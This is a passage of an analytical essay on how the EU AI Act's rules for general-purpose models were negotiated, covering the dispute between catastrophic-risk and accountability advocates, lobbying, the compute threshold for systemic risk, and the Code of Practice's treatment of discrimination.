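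The paper's most far-reaching claim is that the near-term and long-term views will stay at odds as long as one framework "is designed to override the other". Loi and colleagues believe the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory. But they argue that a longtermist who gives overwhelming expected value to preventing extinction cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up the method, so genuine dialogue is impossible while such methods dominate.

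This account of strong longtermism is largely right. Greaves and MacAskill tried to defend their conclusion without assuming that only consequences matter, but Loi and colleagues reply that the two still treat people as containers of value instead of ends in themselves. A strong longtermist may work against discrimination, for example because a divided society would be worse at handling dangerous technology, but the victims' claim to help would then depend partly on how useful helping them was.

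This account does not fit everyone who worries about catastrophe. Most of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec had more immediate concerns, and the Future of Life Institute's *Our position on AI* lists a campaign to ban deepfakes alongside work on AI-enabled weapons. Dialogue was also possible in 2022, when FLI and the rights groups agreed on a letter because none of them had to accept the others' view of what matters most.

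AlgorithmWatch became more open to concerns about catastrophic risk. In 2023 it called warnings that general-purpose AI might end humanity "devoid of any foundation". Two years later it said it took long-term risks seriously, accepted that future people matter and was willing to borrow forecasting methods if they did not push justice and autonomy aside. A footnote describes the companies' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as justified. By then the dispute was more about priorities than about whether catastrophic risks deserved any attention.

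### Testing the distraction claim on the public

Warnings of extinction might make present harms seem less important. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

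One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

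The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the changes in those ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

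| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
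| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. These results are good evidence against a strong effect on individual opinion, although a small effect remains possible.

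The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. None of the participants were from continental Europe. More importantly, a person can rate both kinds of harm highly, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, therefore treats the results as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

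### Who works with whom

Researchers' time is also limited, and each research community might neglect the other's problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

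Among authors who wrote at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would have been about half if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen each other at random. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

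They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, and concluded that the links were fragile. But the figure was 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. Many research networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections. The two communities also overlapped more than the headline figure suggests, since 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

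The study supports the view that the divide exists among researchers as well as campaigners, but it does not establish that warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harm. Specialists in heart disease and cancer may rarely write papers together, but that does not mean either group takes the other's funding. Differences in training could explain the separation, and there were slightly more ethics papers than safety papers over the whole period. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to whether the two groups lobby together.

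### Money and officials' time

The distraction claim matters most for the AI Act when it is about institutions. If warnings of catastrophe lead an authority with ten inspectors to move three of them from hiring software to the most powerful models, complaints about hiring will take longer to resolve, even if every inspector still cares about discrimination. If the warnings instead persuade the government to pay for three more inspectors, those complaints will take no longer than before.

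*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* finds little sign that warnings of catastrophe have drawn attention from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians still acted on present harms, but not whether they would have done more without the warnings. The authors accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, money spent on removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

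Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that enthusiasm for safety had already shifted the AI Act away from structural harm. The evidence is that the Commission's 2021 proposal mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, whereas a Parliament press release on the December 2023 deal referred to ensuring that AI "is safe". This evidence is weak because a press release is not the law, and the 2021 proposal also listed safe AI systems among its objectives.

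The large sums given to safety research do not settle the dispute either. Money from Open Philanthropy was diverted only if it would otherwise have gone to groups like AlgorithmWatch, and Loi and colleagues do not show that it would have. Officials' time is easier to compare, because the same small group of negotiators had to agree on both the rules for general-purpose models and those for police, employers and public authorities before the end of 2023.

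## The 2023 negotiations and the rules they produced

By the start of 2023, the EU's national governments had agreed to postpone the hard decisions about general-purpose AI, and the European Parliament had not yet taken a position. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. In March, the Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that any system able to write complex text without human oversight should count as high-risk. The German conservative Axel Voss replied that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

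Companies reacted quickly. *Byte by byte*, an investigation Corporate Europe Observatory published during the talks, counts 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament that March, more than in any other month of the year.

### The April brief

In April the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's institute and several other researchers published a brief on how the Act should treat general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed it, and AlgorithmWatch urged the German government to adopt its recommendations. The brief's main demand was for duties that developers could not remove with a disclaimer. The digital rights groups and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for something similar in their joint letter of 2022.

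Sarah Myers West of AI Now said that discussions about the brief had begun before ChatGPT's release (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). West wanted "general-purpose AI" to include face recognition software that companies rent through the cloud, such as Amazon's Rekognition. The signatories therefore favoured the Council's definition, which gave image and speech recognition as examples.

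The signatories also warned that narrow methods of testing models could turn oversight into a "superficial checkbox exercise". Researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate these models, and the signatories wanted civil society to take part in that debate. AlgorithmWatch added a note that companies and authorities remain responsible for how they use a model, even when somebody else developed it.

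### Parliament's text on foundation models

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It had dropped the idea of treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and a new Article 28b instead set duties for "foundation models". The term comes from a Stanford University paper and refers to models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

Developers would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. According to Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, they would also have to check their training data for bias. Developers of generative models would have to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These duties would apply to every foundation model, however powerful.

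Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that the text covered general-purpose systems only "to a limited extent". Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company might have to leave the EU if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. The text's requirements fell short of what the campaigners had wanted in 2022, but a Stanford study found that most developers did not yet meet them, especially those on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

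Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the retreat from the high-risk label to lobbying. Of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had reported for 2023 by mid-October, 185 were with companies and trade associations and about one in ten were with civil society. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Voss's objection was reasonable even if companies were making it too, because most of what people do with a chatbot is harmless and the high-risk rules were written for systems with a known purpose.

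Three weeks after the vote, Fortune asked Benifei whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei said that existential risks "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*). He did not appreciate debate about them if it distracted from problems consumers already faced. His examples of what the law was meant to address were mass surveillance, predictive policing, deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. Benifei, who co-led the Parliament's negotiations, thus described the Act almost entirely in terms of the accountability framing, even though its text now included a chapter's worth of duties on models.

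### FLI's demands in July

FLI's proposals for the trilogue (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) came out the same month. The 2022 joint letter had mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control, but *AI Act Trilogue* began with AI pioneers' warnings about advanced systems and described existing models as a step towards AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Its list of particular harms, however, put discrimination against disadvantaged communities first, followed by the danger that small groups could use AI to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

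They supported Article 28b and wanted to strengthen it in several ways:

- It should apply to all general-purpose systems.
- An accredited outside body should assess each system before its developer could sell it.
- Developers should run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, and cut off customers who used a system dangerously.
- Developers should no longer be able to escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, as the Council's text allowed.

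The customer checks suit one kind of harm better than another. They could reveal a customer who wanted help with a pathogen, but would do less about a bank that used a model openly and legally and rejected too many applicants from one part of town.

Brakel and Uuk also argued against splitting general-purpose AI into two classes, as the Parliament had done by separating foundation models from other general-purpose systems. They classified OpenAI's GPT-4 as a foundation model because other companies could build on it, but not Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic then sold only as a finished product. A developer could have avoided the stricter rules for foundation models by not letting other companies build on its model.

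### The autumn proposal for tiers

After the Parliament voted, lobbyists turned to the Commission and the national governments. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that imitated the negotiators' working document, with a column for Meta's preferred wording.

The companies set out their positions in letters that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. In September Google argued that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to remove the Parliament's references to independent experts. Both companies opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. The US government suggested that the experts checking models need only be "sufficiently"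 independent.

In October the governments considered a compromise with several tiers. The top tier would cover "very capable foundation models", with abilities beyond the state of the art that people might not yet fully understand. Independent auditors would check these models regularly, and their developers would need a strong plan for reducing risks. The Future Society, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, estimated that about ten developers would fall into this tier. It had published its own tiered scheme in September.

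The press reported the compromise on 17 October. Microsoft had already written to governments on 13 October that the law should focus "only on the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory takes the date as proof that Microsoft had inside information, and it probably did. The letter also shows that a law aimed at the most powerful models could appeal to a company that wanted fewer rules, because it would exempt all other models. Google instead asked the negotiators to reject the tier, comparing the plan to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing it.

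Late in October the negotiators also agreed in principle on a filter for high-risk systems. A provider could decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area such as employment posed no significant risk, and so avoid most of the duties. More than a hundred civil society organisations called this a "dangerous loophole", and the Parliament's lawyers criticised it. For groups like AlgorithmWatch, this was probably a bigger loss than anything in the dispute over models, because the high-risk rules covered the hiring tools and benefit checks they had spent years investigating.

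### France, Germany and Italy against model rules

In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, preferring codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and for a few weeks it was unclear whether there would be an AI Act.

France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with good access to President Emmanuel Macron, was one of its founding advisers. He ran Mistral's relations with the EU and helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had just raised $500 million. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness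 depended on developing AI in Europe.

Critics doubted that Mistral, with 18 employees, could catch up with Google, and pointed out that Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, was an investor in Mistral. But a government may reasonably want to avoid burdening a young industry, even one that is likely to fail.

The campaign against the three governments brought together groups with different fears. Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* blamed two years of lobbying by American technology companies, joined by French and German ones. It argued that an exemption would move the cost of compliance onto smaller European businesses. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* made the same argument about small businesses, but put more weight on models whose powers "their developers cannot predict". Corporate Europe Observatory stressed bias, copyright, energy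 use and monopoly. It also thought talk of existential risk helped the technology companies by giving them access to politicians and distracting from present harm. It still cited The Future Society on the dangers of the most advanced models.

ControlAI lists the defeat of the exemption among its achievements. The groups made the dispute more public, but it is hard to say how much they changed the outcome. The Parliament had already refused to accept a law without rules for these models and could block the Act by itself.

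### The deal of December 2023

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. Rules for police use of AI had been even more controversial than those for general-purpose models. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

| Position | Models with duties | Main duties | Outside checks |
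|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Reduce risks to safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Independent experts take part |
| FLI, July 2023 | All general-purpose systems | The Parliament's duties, plus customer checks | Accredited body, before sale |
| Tiered compromise, October 2023 | All foundation models, with more for "very capable" ones | Copyright measures for all, risk reduction at the top | Independent auditors at the top |
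| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | None with binding duties | Codes of conduct | None required |
| Final Act | All general-purpose models, with more for those with systemic risk | Documentation and copyright for all, risk reduction at the top | Not required before release, but the Commission can evaluate models |

The final text no longer mentions foundation models and instead has a single category of general-purpose models, with an upper tier for those with systemic risk. Gstrein and colleagues consider the result somewhat more relaxed than the Parliament's version. The difference is large for models below the upper tier. Their developers must describe them, but only developers of upper-tier models must now reduce risks to fundamental rights.

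### Which models the Act covers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but it excludes models still in research or at the prototype stage.

This definition meets the 2022 campaigners' demand that developers have duties however they make their systems available. Its breadth is closer to FLI's position than to the April brief's. Brakel and Uuk had proposed very similar wording, and explained that the word "distinct" was crucial for capturing "only the most disruptive systems". Similar phrases appear in the Stanford paper on foundation models, so the resemblance does not show that FLI supplied the wording. West's example, rented face recognition software, does one thing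 and would normally fall outside the definition. Under its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

Whether a model belongs in the upper tier depends on whether it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises this definition as circular, since the standard is whatever the leading models can do at the time. The definition also fits neither community's concern very well. A model that could help someone design a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, and a model that ranks benefit claimants unfairly may never have been among the most advanced.

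The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text that includes the 2026 amendments, sets out two routes into the upper tier. A model belongs there if tests or other technical methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Providers may argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the tier, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. The Commission says the threshold is under review.

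### Working out the threshold

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic on the numbers in a model, such as a multiplication. A common approximation for the total used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

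Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ operations, or 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The table adds two other cases, OpenAI's GPT-3 and a sparse model. FLI had used GPT-3's bias against Muslims as a main example since 2021. Sparse models, a common design, have many parameters but use only some of them for each token, so only those count.

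| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Smaller hypothetical model | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 60% |
| Larger hypothetical model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% |
| Sparse hypothetical model | 40 billion of 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |

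The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The smaller model, at 6 × 10²⁴, might therefore still exceed the threshold once these are included.

Computation is a useful first sign of danger because models trained with more of it have generally been better at a wide range of tasks, including writing software and answering questions about biology. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, whereas a test for dangerous abilities requires a finished model and someone who knows what to look for. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the AI Office is expected to add benchmarks and other indicators.

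Training computation becomes a worse approximation of a model's ability as methods improve. A better algorithm can produce the same ability with less computation, and a developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Carey makes this point and adds that a model below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure. Carey estimates that about 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025.

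Computation is a much weaker indicator of discrimination. Whether a hiring model treats women fairly depends on the decisions in its training data, how the employer uses its scores and whether a rejected applicant can complain. None of these consistently improves or worsens as computation increases. GPT-3, whose bias had served as an argument for regulating general-purpose models, would need about 32 times as much computation to reach the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model belongs in its stricter tier. SyRI, the much simpler Dutch welfare system, would fall even further short.

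### Annex XIII and a model's reach

When the Commission designates a model itself, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The list, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Annex XIII*, starts with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data and the amount of computation. It also covers the kinds of input and output, how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

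The criteria that count users partly address the accountability side's concerns, because a flaw in a mediocre model can do great harm if thousands of companies build on it, as in the example of one model in 300 products. But the criteria cover the model and its popularity, and none of them measures how it treats different groups of people. Carey also notes that the Act does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. A popular but unexceptional model could qualify if the Commission gave popularity enough weight.

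### The duties in Articles 53, 55 and 56

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation that includes training and test results, and to show it to the authorities on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Their copyright policy must respect the wishes of copyright holders who have reserved their rights, and their public summary of the training content must be "sufficiently detailed".

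The requirement to give other companies information comes closest to meeting the shared demand of 2022. A company that makes hiring software can now find out more about the model its software uses. However, Article 53 does not oblige the developer of an ordinary model to test it for bias or correct it. A rejected job applicant has no right to see the documents and must rely on the rules for high-risk systems.

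The copyright duties address a concern that was not the main cause of either community. Mehtab Khan, one of the researchers behind the April brief, used copyright to explain why regulators should look at development, though. Khan told Hendrix that regulators can't find out whether a music generator copies artists without paying them unless they ask where the company got its data. The disclosure duty survived opposition from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

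Providers who release a model under a free and open licence do not have to supply the documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. Gstrein and colleagues report rumours that this exemption was meant to help companies like Mistral. The exemption can also be justified because anyone can already examine much of an open model.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce systemic risks at EU level. RGPD's *Article 55*, another online copy of the law, includes risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. This matters mainly to people who worry about loss of control, because a highly capable model might do damage inside the company that is training it, while a hiring model rejects no one until an employer uses it.

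These rules include much of what FLI proposed in July, but not customer checks or a compulsory outside assessment. They follow the April brief less closely. The brief warned against settling on narrow tests, but Article 55 requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If standardised tests exist for only a few dangers, this could become the checkbox exercise the signatories feared. But a duty to test without any agreed method would be hard to enforce.

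Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Providers who do not follow an approved code must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. The codes were a concession to governments that had wanted codes of conduct, although the duties themselves are binding and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code should also identify the types of systemic risk. The negotiators thus left the code's eventual drafters to decide the political question of which harms a developer of powerful models must address.

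### What is a systemic risk?

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

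Discrimination easily meets the condition about harm, since it violates a fundamental right, and it can spread through hundreds of products. It is harder to show that the risk is "specific" to the most advanced models, because credit scores, fraud detectors and GPT-3 all showed that much less advanced software can discriminate. If the larger model in the table gives lower ratings to texts by people with Muslim names, it is therefore unclear whether Article 55 requires its developer to correct this.

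On a narrow reading, a model's bias is not a systemic risk if a far weaker model could have the same bias. Fundamental rights would matter only when an advanced capability threatened them, for example if a model could identify and follow political opponents across thousands of sources without human help. Recital 111 supports this reading because it describes systemic risks as ones that "result from particularly high capabilities". The reading also fits the Act's upper tier, since there is little reason to place a duty only on the developers of highly capable models if the risk has nothing to do with capability.

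On a wide reading, the developer must act, because the model's abilities lead so many companies to use it that its bias reaches far more people. *Recital 110* of the AI Act supports this reading. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create duties by itself. This one lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with the ways in which models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". It also lists model fairness among the factors that affect the size of a systemic risk.

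Another weakness of the narrow reading is that, applied strictly, it would exclude disinformation and hacking, since people did both long before advanced models existed. The law can cover them only if a risk counts as "specific" to a capability when the capability makes it much worse. Bias could then qualify too, if someone showed that a more capable model made discrimination more extensive or harder to detect. This seems the best reading of an unclear text. It would cover some discrimination by powerful models but not bias that an ordinary model would cause just as easily.

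In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that one bank's failure will bring down others. Carey argues that the Act stretched the term to cover almost any large effect of AI on society, giving an official name to uncertainty without reducing it. Carey also expected developers, who have most of the technical expertise, to concentrate on risks they can measure. The dispute over the definition continued when experts drafted the Code of Practice.

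### Why the law has two tiers

ChatGPT's release explains the timing of the rules better than their design. It made general-purpose AI urgent for politicians who had been happy to postpone the issue, but FLI had raised it in 2021, and the Council had written three versions of the rules before the release. A law made in response to ChatGPT's popularity might also have used the number of users as its main threshold. The Act's main threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, and the Commission considers the number of users only when it designates a model individually.

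Industry pressure explains some of the Act's limits. Microsoft wanted the law to concentrate on the most capable models and to drop independent experts, and the final text comes close to doing both. But the Act also includes the upper tier that Google had opposed and the copyright disclosure that several companies had opposed, and lawmakers rejected the companies' argument that only uses should matter. The number of lobby meetings is evidence of who had access to officials, but not of which arguments persuaded them.

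The copyright dispute accounts for two of the duties that apply to every provider. It has little to do with the upper tier, because artists and publishers have as much reason to care about a small model that copied their work as about a large one.

Support for national champions is a more plausible reason for keeping duties on ordinary models light. Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters. By the formula above, a model of that size would have passed the threshold only if trained on about 240 trillion tokens, far more than anyone used at the time. Mistral was therefore below the threshold for the moment, while the largest American models were above it. This does not prove that the negotiators chose the number for Mistral's benefit, because a threshold meant for the most capable models would have had the same effect.

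Stricter duties for more capable models fit the catastrophic risk framing best, and The Future Society had proposed something similar. But FLI wanted outside assessments and risk duties for all general-purpose systems. Under the proposals in its July paper, the developer of a model like GPT-3 would have had to deal with the model's bias, so it would be wrong to conclude that people worried about catastrophe traded away protection from discrimination. The tier was acceptable to them, to Microsoft and eventually to the three governments, for different reasons, and the available documents do not show whose support mattered most.

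The organisations behind the 2022 letter had never had to say which models mattered most, and the negotiators decided this for them. The negotiators could defend the result by pointing to the rest of the Act, since a biased model would still come under the high-risk rules once an employer used it to choose staff. Benifei had described the law similarly in July. But this defence worked only if the high-risk rules took effect and providers did not use the new filter to avoid them.

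## The Code of Practice and the place of discrimination, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, but it left the list of those risks to a code of practice. In September 2024 the AI Office chose 13 outside experts to write the code. Their first two drafts required every signatory to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, in March 2025, made this optional. Digital rights groups, two organisations known for their work on catastrophic risk, and several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act all objected. The final text of 10 July 2025 partly reversed the change.

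### The drafters and their method

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist who directs a research foundation in Alicante; Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar in Frankfurt | Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the Stanford paper on foundation models; Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor in Ottawa |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, an AI governance researcher at Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, a designer who had worked for DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute |
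| 3. Technical measures against them | Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist | Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge researcher who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| 4. Companies' internal governance | Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament | Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford; Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI |

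The last three groups wrote the rules on systemic risk, and several of their nine members had ties to the catastrophic risk community. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Anderljung's centre grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. None of the nine came from AlgorithmWatch or EDRi. But Ziosi had studied bias in a predictive policing tool in Chicago, and Schaake had spent ten years as a legislator.

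About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the Code. The drafters received 427 submissions before they started writing, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Commenters had two weeks for the first draft and less than three for the third, and these short deadlines favoured organisations with staff to spare. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers.

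### Four versions of the risk list

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic | Other risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Providers could identify more, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy violations | Compulsory |
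| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research | Providers had to consider several more, including privacy violations and sexual abuse images | Compulsory |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A list for "potential consideration", including risks to fundamental rights | Optional |
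| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Providers must look for systemic risks in five broad categories, including fundamental rights | Providers must consider it, but assess it fully only if they find it systemic |

Accounts of the drafting disagree about when treating discrimination as a systemic risk became optional. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from a Brussels think tank, date the change to the second draft, while Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, date it to the third. The drafts show that the later date is right, since the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still includes "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. The confusion may come from that draft's new lower tier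 of additional risks, which mentions harm from "model malfunction or bias".

The second draft's description of discrimination came close to what the campaigners of 2022 had feared. It covered the use of models in important automated decisions about large numbers of people, and the spread of illegal discrimination from one model to many products. It left out cases where someone deliberately used a model to discriminate.

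Even while discrimination was a compulsory item on the list, accountability groups were unhappy with its place there. CDT Europe, a Brussels organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, complained that the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put speculative dangers such as loss of control ahead of discrimination, for which there was plenty of evidence. It also wanted to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the draft's wording on discrimination. A model that failed a small minority might never harm enough people to count as large-scale, although protecting minorities is a main purpose of discrimination law. European law also permits some unfair distinctions, such as some based on a person's social and economic position.

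CDT Europe also doubted that the models then available made cyberattacks or biological weapons much more dangerous than existing technology did. That was defensible in late 2024, but the evidence on cyberattacks has since become much stronger, which weakens the case for ranking risks by how well documented they were at the time.

### Why the drafters made discrimination optional

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives two reasons for the shorter list. The drafters wanted to concentrate on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, the phrase in Article 3(65) of the Act. They also thought that some of the risks they had removed were serious but better handled by other rules, namely the Act's rules on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets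 Act (which covers dominant technology companies).

The drafters also argued, with good reason, that harm to people's rights arises more clearly in the finished product than in the model. The maker of a hiring tool knows which jobs it is for, what counts as a qualification and how employers use the scores, while the model's developer may know none of this. A test for bias in English CVs would be a poor guide to bias in a tool that ranks nurses in Portugal. By contrast, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in almost any product, and no company further down the supply chain is better placed than the developer to detect that danger.

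After the change, providers still had to define tiers of severity, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable, but only for the four selected risks. The drafters described the others as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". They also dropped a commitment to record how many businesses and people used a model, because the Act did not require it and most companies probably kept such records anyway. The Commission considers those numbers when deciding whether a popular model belongs in the Act's upper tier.

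### Gaps in the other laws

A week after the third draft appeared, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examined whether the other laws would address discrimination by general-purpose models. Many products built on these models fall outside the high-risk rules. If a writing assistant produces weaker job references for women, the Act may not require its maker to detect this.

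The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but its rules work badly when the fault is in the underlying model. The toolmaker has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it usually cannot retrain another company's model. The Act's rule on checking training data for bias does not help if another company holds the data. Only public authorities and some private deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

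The laws outside the AI Act also have gaps. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess these risks. The GDPR protects personal data, but how it applies to a trained model depends on the case.

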